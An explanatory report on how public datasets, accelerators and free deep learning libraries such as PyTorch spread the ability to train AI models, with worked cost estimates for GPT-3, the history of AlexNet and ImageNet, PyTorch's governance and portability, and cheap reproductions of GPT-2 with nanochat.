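# How public datasets, processors and deep learning libraries spread the ability to train AI models

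## What training a model requires and how the ability to do it spreads

Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI ability from the first developer to have it to others. The first developer usually works at the frontier, meaning on the most capable models of the time. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Later developers can often reach the same ability for far less, because chips and training methods have since improved and much of what a training run needs is free to download.

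### What a training run consumes

The models in this report are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers call these strengths weights or parameters, and training means setting them. A program feeds examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with new examples for as long as the budget allows. For a language model, the examples are text and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses general text. Post-training covers the later stages, which shape the model's behaviour and skills.

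The size of a text dataset is measured in tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, on 300 billion of them. *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Li's technical summary for the cloud company Lambda, lists their sources: about 180 billion came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; 10 billion from Wikipedia; and the rest from two collections of books and a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Anyone could have downloaded most of this text in 2020, although OpenAI did the filtering itself.

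Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which splits into many small calculations that can run in parallel. Accelerators are processors built for this work. The most common are graphics cards (GPUs), and Google makes its own type, the TPU. One accelerator is rarely enough, because training would take too long and the model may not fit in its memory. GPT-3's weights alone take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the largest single GPU that Li considered held 48 gigabytes, so OpenAI had to split the model across many GPUs.

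A deep learning library, such as the free PyTorch, is the software developers use to program those chips. The developer defines the network's layers. The library calculates how each weight contributed to the error, a task that is tedious and error-prone by hand, and sends the arithmetic to the accelerators.

Training a model also takes skilled engineers, and their skill can't be downloaded like a dataset or a library. Keeping thousands of accelerators busy on one job is hard, and a team that does it badly pays for chips that sit idle or runs that fail halfway. Skill and money are therefore partly interchangeable.

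### The arithmetic of a training run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model, and a short formula gives it to a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the six operations from the two steps of training. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so each token takes two operations per parameter. Working backwards from the error to a correction for every parameter takes about twice as many, or four more. The formula leaves out a term that grows with the length of text the model processes at once. For GPT-3, with layers 12,288 numbers wide and an input of 2,048 tokens, that term adds less than 2%.

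Training compute depends on the product of parameters and tokens, so a developer can use more of one and less of the other without changing the amount of compute, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. DeepMind's later Chinchilla model used about twenty, and at that ratio GPT-3's compute would be enough to train a model of roughly 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Making the best use of a given amount of compute can therefore require far more data than OpenAI used in 2020, which makes large public datasets more valuable.

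Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens takes about 6 × 1.75×10^11 × 3×10^11, or 3.15×10^23, operations. A well-run job might sustain 400 trillion useful operations a second on an H100, the Nvidia accelerator that went on sale in 2022. Its rated peak is more than twice that, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At the sustained rate, training would take about 219,000 chip-hours, which is 25 years on one H100 or nine days on a thousand of them. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $660,000.

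Three dollars an hour is a fair middle figure for renting an H100 in late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) lists a mid-October price of $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Renting H100s to train GPT-3 would cost about $600,000 at the lower price and $770,000 at the higher.

In 2020 Li estimated that the same run would cost $4.6 million at the lowest cloud price available for the V100, an earlier Nvidia chip.

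| | Li's estimate, 2020 | Same run on H100s, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3.14×10^23 | 3.15×10^23 |
| Assumed speed per chip, operations a second | 28 trillion | 400 trillion |
| Chip-hours | 3.1 million | 219,000 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 |
| Cost | $4.6 million | $660,000 |

Later authors usually quote the 2020 figure as "at least" $4.6 million, but it is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. Li assumed that the V100 ran at its full theoretical speed, which no real job reaches, so the true cost could be higher. Li also left out the chip's special matrix circuits, which would have made it faster and lowered the cost. Neither column includes salaries, data preparation or failed attempts.

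The sevenfold fall in the table comes entirely from hardware. Each chip does fourteen times the work and rents for twice the price, while the model and the training text stay the same. A developer who wanted to match GPT-3's performance without copying its design could have saved money much sooner. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match that performance for a tenth of the 2020 price.

### Three routes by which an ability spreads

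A developer can repeat a model's training from scratch by gathering open data, using a free library, and buying or renting accelerators. The developer pays the full price of the compute at current rates and controls the whole training process. Fully open models make this easier because their makers publish the training data and code along with the weights.

Downloading a model that someone else has trained is much cheaper than training one. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, usually without the training data. According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it may take a cluster of only a few. Someone who downloads a model pays nothing for its training but gets only what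 the maker chose to release. The *International AI Safety Report* stresses that nobody can recall weights once they have been released.

Distillation lies between the two. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which the developer may own, have downloaded or simply be paying to use. This can greatly reduce the model's size and the compute needed to train it. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, cites the early case of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, the model it copied, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the original training compute. The boundary between distillation and training anew is blurred, because training on a public dataset that contains text written by other models involves some distillation.

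The eight cases that follow are mainly about training a model from scratch. A leading developer has less power to block this route than any other, because it doesn't depend on that developer's weights or products.

### Why costs fall while the leaders stay ahead

The GPT-3 figures show a fixed ability getting cheaper. They do not show whether the developers who benefit are catching up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a small model that treats the two questions together. A developer spends *i* dollars on compute. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms convert the operations into performance *p*, by which they mean something directly measurable, such as a language model's error on text held back from training. Hence

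p = f_a(f_h(i))

More money buys more operations, and more operations produce better performance. Each year, the same amount of money also buys more operations, and the same number of operations produces better performance.

Each year, the same sum buys more operations, and better algorithms get more out of each one. A developer whose spending stays fixed can therefore train a better model, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Because performance rises with spending, a developer can also match the previous year's performance for less money, which is the access effect. In one public benchmark, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

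Both effects come from the same shift in the curve relating spending to performance, which is why leaders can keep their lead while abilities spread. At any given moment, developers who spend more get more performance. When the curve shifts, a small developer reaches the level a large one had before, but the large one has advanced further. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with an unnamed "Capability X", which a large investor reaches first, a mid-sized company next and an individual last. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor is well past it.

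A simplified version gives the length of the delay. Suppose efficiency gains multiply the value of each dollar by *g* each year, and the leader spends *R* times as much as the follower. The follower then matches the leader's present performance after log *R* / log *g* years. If *g* is 10, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget is two years behind, and one with a ten-thousandth is four years behind. The delay stays constant as long as the ratio of budgets does.

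The actual value of *g* is uncertain, and nearly all the uncertainty is about algorithms. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. It uses a measure that also appears in US export rules, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For software, Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a Berkeley institute that works on AI risk, suggests an even faster rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the performance effect directly by comparing models trained on similar amounts of compute, and its estimates of the yearly improvement differ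 by a factor of sixteen.

Multiplying Epoch AI's best guesses for chips and software gives a *g* of about 15, which puts the developer with a hundredth of the budget about 20 months behind. Across the software interval, the lag ranges from about one year to four. These lags are calculated from assumed rates rather than observed.

Computing power also doesn't get cheaper for everyone at once. Epoch AI's trend is for chip purchases, but the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). For a small developer who owns no hardware, f_h got worse over those months.

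### Where the assumptions give way

The basic model assumes that every developer has equal access to efficiency gains, that each developer's spending stays constant, that there is enough data to train on, and that performance has no ceiling. Pilz and colleagues drop these assumptions one at a time later in their paper, and newer evidence is relevant to most of them.

The weakest assumption is that everyone has equal access to methods and hardware. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023, so a new method may now reach outsiders only when it leaks, when its inventors change jobs or when somebody else has the same idea. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, and probably pay less to use them than their customers do.

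Even well-known methods may help developers with little compute less than those with more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help more as compute increases: the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer used in today's language models, and the shift towards more tokens per parameter. According to Epoch AI's account of the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If that pattern holds, the access effect is weaker for developers with little compute than a single average rate implies. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23.

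Pilz and colleagues judged that a shortage of data was not yet holding back general-purpose models, but they warned that a developer with exclusive access to good data could gain a considerable advantage. That warning looks more pressing now. Epoch AI suspects that most software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on such data, Epoch notes, and it is not in any public archive.

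A ceiling on performance would help followers catch up with the leaders. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that extra spending barely improved the leaders' programs while everyone else caught up. Steeply diminishing returns have a similar effect. In the fits by Kaplan and colleagues, ten times the compute lowers a language model's error by only about 11%. The importance of such a small difference depends on the use. In trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a slight advantage can be very valuable.

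The cost of frontier training runs is rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so assuming constant spending understates the leaders' advantage. With *g* at 15, a follower whose budget stays the same falls a further five or six months behind the leader every year. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, though that money pays for running models as well as training them.

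For safety, the access effect matters more than who leads. If dangerous abilities, such as help with designing a pathogen, first appear in the most expensive models, a government that supervises the few companies able to afford them will see those abilities early. But Pilz and colleagues expect such oversight to cover the worst risks only "for a time", because cheaper training lets developers outside its view build the same thing. Barnett argues that if rules apply above a set amount of training compute, the threshold has to keep dropping, and it becomes unworkable if one consumer GPU is ever enough to train a dangerous model. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) cite a count of 29 organisations that had already trained models with more compute than GPT-3 used. They argue that tracking ever smaller developers would be both impractical and undesirable,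 so societies also need defences that work whoever trained the model.

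## AlexNet and PyTorch: a public image set, gaming cards and shared code

AlexNet is a neural network that names the main object in a photograph. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, then graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it in 2012 with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, and won that year's ImageNet challenge, an annual image recognition contest, by a wide margin. They trained it on a home computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. The photographs were free to download and the processors were ordinary gaming cards, but Krizhevsky had to write the crucial parts of the software himself. Within a few years, anyone could use free libraries instead.

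### A million labelled photographs

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist now at Stanford, began planning ImageNet in 2006. She wanted pictures for every noun in English, when most of her field cared more about better models than bigger datasets. She took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. For each set, her team queried several image search engines. An engine would return at most a thousand pictures per search, so the team also searched for longer phrases ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and for translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

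Search results contain many mistakes, so somebody had to check every picture. The first plan was to use undergraduates. Fei-Fei Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, give the calculation that ended that plan: 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate pictures each, three people checking each picture, and a speed of two pictures a second. One person working without a break would need 600 million seconds, or 19 years. At eight hours a day and 250 days a year, the work would take more than 80 years.

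The team turned instead to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, where 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked the pictures between 2007 and 2010. Each worker saw a batch of pictures with a definition and marked those that showed the object. Several workers judged each picture independently. People agree more easily on whether a picture shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat, so the number of votes had to vary. For each category, the team collected at least ten votes on each of a sample of pictures and used them to estimate how reliable a given pattern of votes was. It then gathered votes on the remaining pictures until each reached a set level of confidence. When a separate group of people checked samples from 80 categories, 99.7% of the labels were right.

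By 2014 ImageNet held 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories. The contest used a subset of 1,000 categories, with 1.28 million training images in 2012. PASCAL VOC, the contest Li's team modelled theirs on, had about 22,000 images in 20 categories. Li and Deng list "free of charge" among their goals for ImageNet, so the Toronto team did not have to pay for the labelling, the largest cost of its project.

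### Two gaming cards and a year of tuning

Graphics cards suited neural networks because both neural networks and 3D graphics require many small calculations in parallel. Using the cards for anything other than graphics was awkward until 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, a free platform for writing general-purpose programs for its cards. Krizhevsky used it to write cuda-convnet, a program for training convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the picture, so the network can find the same pattern wherever it appears.

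AlexNet has eight layers and 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which sold for roughly $500 each when new. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so he split each layer's units evenly between the two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that training took five to six days, with about 90 passes through the images.

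The contest counted an answer as wrong only if the right label was missing from a program's five best guesses. By that measure, the Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%. The Toronto team got its result by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which it had first trained on all 15 million images then in ImageNet. One network alone had an error rate of 18.2%, still eight points lower than the runner-up's. The training time of five or six days was also for one network, and Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining before he had a winning version.

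AlexNet's published layer sizes are enough to estimate its training compute. A convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions in the image, so the rule of six operations per parameter doesn't work. Counting layer by layer gives about 1.45 billion operations to classify an image and three times as many to train on it. Ninety passes through the data take about 5×10^17 operations, less than a 600,000th of GPT-3's training compute. An H100 sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about 20 minutes, for about a dollar in rent, although a network this small would probably leave much of the chip idle.

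### What each input contributed

A large dataset alone did not much improve the results of established methods. The runner-up in 2012 used the same photographs as AlexNet, but its entry averaged several classifiers built on hand-designed image features. It did little better than the best entry of 2010, which had an error rate of 28.2%.

Fast processors alone had not been enough either. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and others at Jürgen Schmidhuber's lab in Switzerland trained a convolutional network called DanNet on GPUs and won four image recognition contests. The datasets were much smaller than ImageNet, and according to Hsu the results did not change the field. Krizhevsky also first wrote his code, cuda-convnet, for a small dataset, CIFAR-10, which contains tens of thousands of tiny pictures. He then extended it to several GPUs for ImageNet.

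Software made it possible to use the image set and the gaming cards together. Backpropagation, the method for working out how to correct each weight, dated from the 1980s. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that deep networks had lacked "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". Even in 2012, applying convolutional networks to large numbers of detailed photographs required too much computation without a very efficient GPU program, and no suitable program was available.

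Both data and memory were limited when the team trained AlexNet. The images could support a network too big for one card, so the team used two. Yet 1.2 million images were too few for the network's 60 million parameters, and it tended to memorise them instead of learning general patterns. To counter this, the team trained on shifted and mirrored crops of each picture and switched off a random half of the units in some layers at each step. They write that without the crops they would have had to use much smaller networks.

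These techniques came partly from published research, as did the simple type of unit that made training several times faster. But few people in 2012 had the programming skill to write the same code. Hinton told the Computer History Museum that "Alex made it work".

The AlexNet team published its GPU code, and others rebuilt the network from the paper. The original 2012 source code came out only in 2025, after five years of talks with Google, which had bought the team's company. According to Hsu, almost none of the leading papers in computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. By the time the ImageNet contest ended in 2017, the best error rate had fallen to about 3%.

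### How a library replaces the hand-written code

In 2012, anyone who changed a network's design had to derive and code the backward calculation of the corrections, and also had to make everything run fast on a GPU. Deep learning libraries took over both jobs.

Deep learning libraries now do the backward calculation by automatic differentiation. Suppose a network has two weights, the input is 2 and the right answer is 5. The first layer multiplies the input by w₁ = 3, giving h = 6. The second multiplies h by w₂ = 0.5, giving a prediction p = 3. The loss, which measures the error, is (p − 5)² = 4. To find how the loss responds to each weight, the library applies the chain rule of calculus, working backwards from the loss and multiplying by the effect of one step at a time.

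| Quantity | Value | Change in loss per unit increase |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction p | 3 | 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 |
| Second weight w₂ | 0.5 | −4 × h = −24 |
| Middle value h | 6 | −4 × w₂ = −2 |
| First weight w₁ | 3 | −2 × input = −4 |

Both weights have negative slopes, so raising them lowers the loss. If the program subtracts a hundredth of its slope from each weight, w₁ becomes 3.04 and w₂ becomes 0.74. The prediction rises to 4.50 and the loss drops from 4 to 0.25.

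A cruder method, which gives nearly the same slopes, is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and measure how much the loss changes. Raising w₁ by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.0399, close to the 0.04 expected from the table. But this method needs a separate run for every weight, or 60 million runs for each step of AlexNet's training. Working backwards gives all the slopes at once and takes about twice as much computation as a single run.

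In PyTorch the example takes five lines:

```python
import torch
w1 = torch.tensor(3.0, requires_grad=True)
w2 = torch.tensor(0.5, requires_grad=True)
loss = (w2 * (w1 * 2.0) - 5.0) ** 2
loss.backward()   # w1.grad is now -4 and w2.grad is -24
```

PyTorch records each operation as the program runs. Each operation has a rule for calculating its derivative, and PyTorch works backward through the record, applying these rules to calculate the derivative of the whole formula. Users can therefore change the formula without working out its derivative by hand.

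PyTorch gets its speed from prebuilt GPU routines. A GPU can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory, so a good routine loads a block of numbers into the small, fast memory on the chip and reuses them as much as possible before fetching more. These routines take a long time to write because the best block size depends on the chip and on the shape of the data. Nvidia began distributing cuDNN, a tuned set of routines for neural networks, in 2014. When a user calls for a matrix multiplication or a convolution, PyTorch runs a suitable routine automatically.

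Several deep learning libraries came before PyTorch. Theano, from the University of Montreal, was already deriving gradients from formulas and compiling them for GPUs before AlexNet. Torch, which dates from 2002, offered ready-made layers that users could stack, but they had to program in Lua, a language few scientists knew. Caffe, from Berkeley, let users describe a network in a configuration file and download trained weights, including those of an AlexNet copy. Google's TensorFlow, released in 2015, could spread work over many machines, but users had to define the whole calculation as a fixed graph before running it. PyTorch, which Facebook (now Meta) launched in 2016, brought Torch's methods to Python and ran each line immediately. This made errors easier to find and suited networks whose shape changes with each input, such as those that follow the grammar of a sentence.

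### Splitting a model over many processors

The way Krizhevsky split AlexNet between two cards was specific to that network, and larger models needed general tools for the same job. The simplest method, data parallelism, puts a full copy of the model on every chip, gives each copy different examples and averages the corrections. It fails when the model is too large to fit on one chip.

Training a model takes more memory than storing its weights. In a common setup, it takes 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its slope, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and the running averages used to update it. A model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would need 2.8 terabytes, the entire memory of 35 H100s, plus more for intermediate results.

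Nvidia's Megatron-LM, from 2019, splits the large matrices inside each layer. Every chip multiplies its own part, and the chips then combine their results, much as AlexNet's two cards did at certain layers. The chips exchange data many times in each step, so this works best when the connections between them are very fast. DeepSpeed, which Microsoft released in 2020, uses the simpler scheme of giving each chip different examples, but removes the duplicated data. Each chip stores only its share of the weights, slopes and running averages, and fetches the rest of a layer just before using it. With 64 chips, the 2.8 terabytes come to about 44 gigabytes per chip, which fits on an H100. PyTorch later added its own version, called fully sharded data parallel.

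All of these tools are free, and a developer can combine them. The developer still needs chips and a fast network to connect them, and someone has to choose a combination of tools that keeps the chips busy.

### What shared libraries did for research

In *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI*, the computer scientists Stoica, Song and colleagues (2017) described how access had already widened. Free software spared researchers the cost of building or licensing their own, and cloud companies rented out processors. Researchers could test an idea on many GPUs for a few thousand dollars, which Stoica and colleagues call "unthinkable a decade ago".

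*How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on how libraries changed research, based on interviews with 23 people working in machine learning. All of them used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, a newer library from Google, according to a summary by Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell. In 2016 at least five libraries had large shares of the market. By June 2022, PyTorch accounted for 62% of the public code accompanying research papers, TensorFlow for 7% and JAX for 1%. Several interviewees had left TensorFlow because they found its fixed graphs confusing, and Google eventually adopted PyTorch's style in TensorFlow 2.0.

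Once people converged on a few libraries, they could easily reuse each other's work. The interviewees also described faster experiments and online communities where users answer each other's questions, become contributors and sometimes get hired by the company behind the library. But these benefits went mostly to deep learning. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell compare PyTorch with Fast Downward, the leading free tool for automated planning, an older branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions. PyTorch users can usually solve a problem with one web search. Even installing Fast Downward takes some knowledge of operating systems, and most of the bugs the two researchers looked up had no answer outside its own forum.

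They suspect that this difference in convenience has drawn more researchers to deep learning than its scientific merits justify, though interviews can't establish whether it has. Deep learning also attracted users because it worked, as the 2012 contest showed before any of today's dominant libraries existed.

### Who pays for free software

Large companies have paid for most of this development. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell give three commercial reasons: a popular library helps with recruitment, gives its sponsor some influence over the field, and makes the sponsor's other products more valuable. For example, Meta's face recognition and image captioning improved because outsiders used PyTorch, and cloud companies gain when more people need processors. Individual developers can also play a part. *Why Companies “Democratise” Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of companies that gave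 software to non-profit foundations, finds that developers inside the company often pushed for the donation.

Meta transferred formal control of PyTorch to the non-profit Linux Foundation in September 2022. A new PyTorch Foundation took charge, with a governing board that included Google Cloud and Microsoft. More than 18,000 organisations had used the library by then, according to ITPro's *Meta passes PyTorch ownership to Linux Foundation*.

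Meta's handover of PyTorch made it possible to test whether control of a project affects who contributes, even when the code is free. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) tracked 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023. Meta's employees were about a third of them but made over 70% of the changes to the code. After the handover, participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher, while Meta's rose briefly and then fell, leaving only a small net gain in contributors. The whole outside increase came from chipmakers. Companies that only used PyTorch, such as app developers and cloud providers, contributed as much as before.

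Yue and Nagle explain this by the risk each group runs. A chipmaker that adapts PyTorch to its hardware can't use that work elsewhere, and while Meta was in charge, it could have changed course and made the work useless, whereas an app developer has less to lose. The explanation fits the pattern well, and the result held when they used TensorFlow contributors as a comparison group, since Google still controlled that library. But the 72 outside companies they studied made only about 7% of all changes, so a 25% rise in their participation did little to replace Meta's work.

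The PyTorch Foundation has since taken in other projects. In December 2026, the website that carries Simpson's *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (2026) listed DeepSpeed, the model-serving program vLLM, and Ray, which distributes work over many machines. The Foundation reports in *PyTorch Conference North America 2026* (2026) that attendance at its main conference grew from about 300 to more than 3,000 in 2025, and that the October 2026 meeting drew over 3,500. Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and the chipmakers Cambricon and Huawei, all Chinese companies, took part in the Foundation's Shanghai conference in September 2026. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China but generally don't cover published code.

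### Free code on one company's chips

PyTorch is free to use and modify, but for most of its history it has run best on Nvidia's GPUs. CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software for programming those GPUs, is also free but works only with Nvidia's chips. PyTorch users may therefore have little choice of hardware, and the more people write code for CUDA, the harder it is for rival chips to attract users.

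The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the wider problem a "hardware lottery", in which an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades, until GPUs arrived. One of her more recent examples is the capsule network, which Hinton helped develop after AlexNet to address weaknesses in convolutional networks. It needs operations that are hard to express as large matrix multiplications, so it runs badly on GPUs and TPUs.

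Hooker also took part in the first attempt to measure how well library code moves between chips. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) selected more than 60 functions from each of three libraries, combining the 20 most used with a random selection of others. They ran each function's own tests on an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU, and counted a function as passing only if all its tests ran.

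| Library | Functions that passed on the GPU | Functions that passed on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 1.12 | 92% | 57% |
| TensorFlow 2.11 | 78% | 71% |
| JAX 0.4.8 | 98% | 97% |

Among PyTorch's most used functions, 46% failed wholly or partly on the TPU, compared with 44% overall. Of the PyTorch functions that ran, about 81% took more than ten times as long on the TPU, and one that sorts numbers went from 0.16 milliseconds to 948. But in JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, 92% of functions ran faster on the TPU.

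The slowdowns probably exaggerate what a typical developer would have faced. TPU software compiles a calculation before running it. A short test of a single function can spend most of its time on that step, whereas a training run repeats the same calculation for days. The standard convolution function that AlexNet would use took only 46% longer on the TPU. The failures are harder to dismiss, because one missing function can stop a whole program. JAX's results show that a free library can run well on both kinds of chip when its developers design for that. The study did not cover GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor, so it doesn't show how hard it was to switch between Nvidia and AMD chips.

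PyTorch has since become less dependent on vendor-written routines. PyTorch 2.0, released in 2023, can generate many GPU routines itself using Triton, a language from OpenAI that now also supports AMD's chips. The PyTorch Foundation lists compilers and hardware support among the improvements in its 2025 releases. Helion, another of its projects, lets programmers write a routine in Python and automates much of the tuning for a particular chip. The October 2026 conference had a keynote session on running PyTorch natively on Trainium, Amazon's accelerator (PyTorch Foundation, *Announcements*, 2026). Huawei has gone further by writing its own replacement for CUDA.

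Chipmakers have a strong reason to do this work, and Yue and Nagle's results suggest that neutral governance encouraged them. But Nvidia also contributes to PyTorch, so more activity by chipmakers does not necessarily reduce dependence on Nvidia. Stated support for a chip is also weak evidence of how well a library runs on it. All three libraries that Mince and colleagues tested were already described as portable.

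## GPT-2: a 2019 model matched for under $100

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Its largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI withheld it until November for fear that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. Although the weights have been free to download ever since, people have continued to train equivalent models for less and less money. Because the target stays the same, these repeated efforts show unusually clearly how far the access effect has lowered costs.

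### The cost in 2019 and in 2026

The $43,008 cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 is an estimate from outside OpenAI. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2026) bases it on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. He took these inputs from a 2019 Reddit thread and a description of the model on the sharing site Hugging Face. Google's $8 rate covered a board of four chips, so the 32 "chips" were presumably 32 boards. The estimate doesn't account for salaries, failed runs or any discount.

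On 29 January 2026, Karpathy trained a model for 3.04 hours on eight rented H100s and beat GPT-2's test score. At $3 per chip-hour, the run cost $73, about 1/590 of what training GPT-2 cost in 2019. The 3.04 hours include only training steps, so the full bill would be slightly higher.

The program he used, nanochat, has about 1,000 lines of code, mostly ordinary PyTorch. The training text was FineWeb-Edu, a free collection of web pages filtered for educational value. A cloud company rents out the eight-GPU machine by the hour, and the same code can run on a single GPU but takes eight times as long. Karpathy took most of his speed improvements from a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, described below.

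According to the log in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, training took 4.33×10^19 operations. Each H100 therefore sustained about 490 trillion operations a second, roughly half its rated peak. The step count implies that the model was trained on only 8.8 billion tokens.

Others can submit faster versions, and the record fell quickly in early 2026.

| Date (2026) | Hours | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
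|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | Starting version |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit numbers in most of the arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | Twice as many tokens per step |
| 3 March | 2.02 | $48 | A different dataset |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by an AI agent |

The largest time saving, 27%, came from switching to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset. A user suggested it after Karpathy had tried three other public datasets without success.

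RepoPilot, a site that summarises code repositories, lists a sixth record of 1.65 hours, set on 14 March. That run used 13.2 chip-hours, which would cost $36 to $47 at late-2026 rents. The two-hour version costs about $15, by nanochat's estimate, on spare capacity that the cloud company can reclaim at any moment. When Karpathy first released the program in October 2025, it took about 12 hours to slightly outperform GPT-2, as the programmer Simon Willison noted at the time.

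### What the test score means

Karpathy's target is GPT-2's CORE score, which is an average over 22 tests. They include school science questions and passages for which the model has to pick the most sensible ending. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, about a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect answers. On a test with four options per question, that would mean 44% correct.

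The score varies between runs. Karpathy ran the March ClimbMix version seven times with identical settings and got scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677. The average just beat GPT-2, but three of the seven runs fell short. The version of 9 March beat GPT-2 by a wider margin, averaging 0.2690 over five runs.

Two models with the same score can still have different strengths. FineWeb-Edu favours explanatory text, which probably helps more with science questions than with imitating a forum argument. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broader mix of pages that Reddit users had linked to.

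By current standards, both models can do very little. *nanochat-d24* (2026) gives results for a version of Karpathy's model that a hobbyist trained on one gaming card. Before post-training, the model scored 23.6% on MMLU, a four-option exam where guessing scores 25%, and solved none of the primary-school maths word problems in GSM8K. Post-training on worked examples raised its MMLU score to 35% and its GSM8K score to 10%, and further trial-and-error training on maths raised the GSM8K score to 16.5%. Some of the first improvement probably came from learning to answer in the required format. Karpathy compares talking to such a model to talking to a kindergartener, and suggests asking it who you are to see it make up an answer.

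Even this level is hard to reach on an ordinary home computer. Another hobbyist spent about 465 hours training a nanochat model on a mid-range gaming card with 12 gigabytes of memory, compared with 24 chip-hours for the January record. *nanochat-d24-base-champion* reports a CORE score of only 0.1514 for the hobbyist's model.

### Where the saving came from

Karpathy had already repeated GPT-2's training once, in mid-2024. That run took 24 hours on eight H100s and cost $672. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, cites estimates by two analysts. One of them, Hans Gundlach, compared the $672 with a 2019 cost of $50,000 and split the 74-fold saving into three parts.

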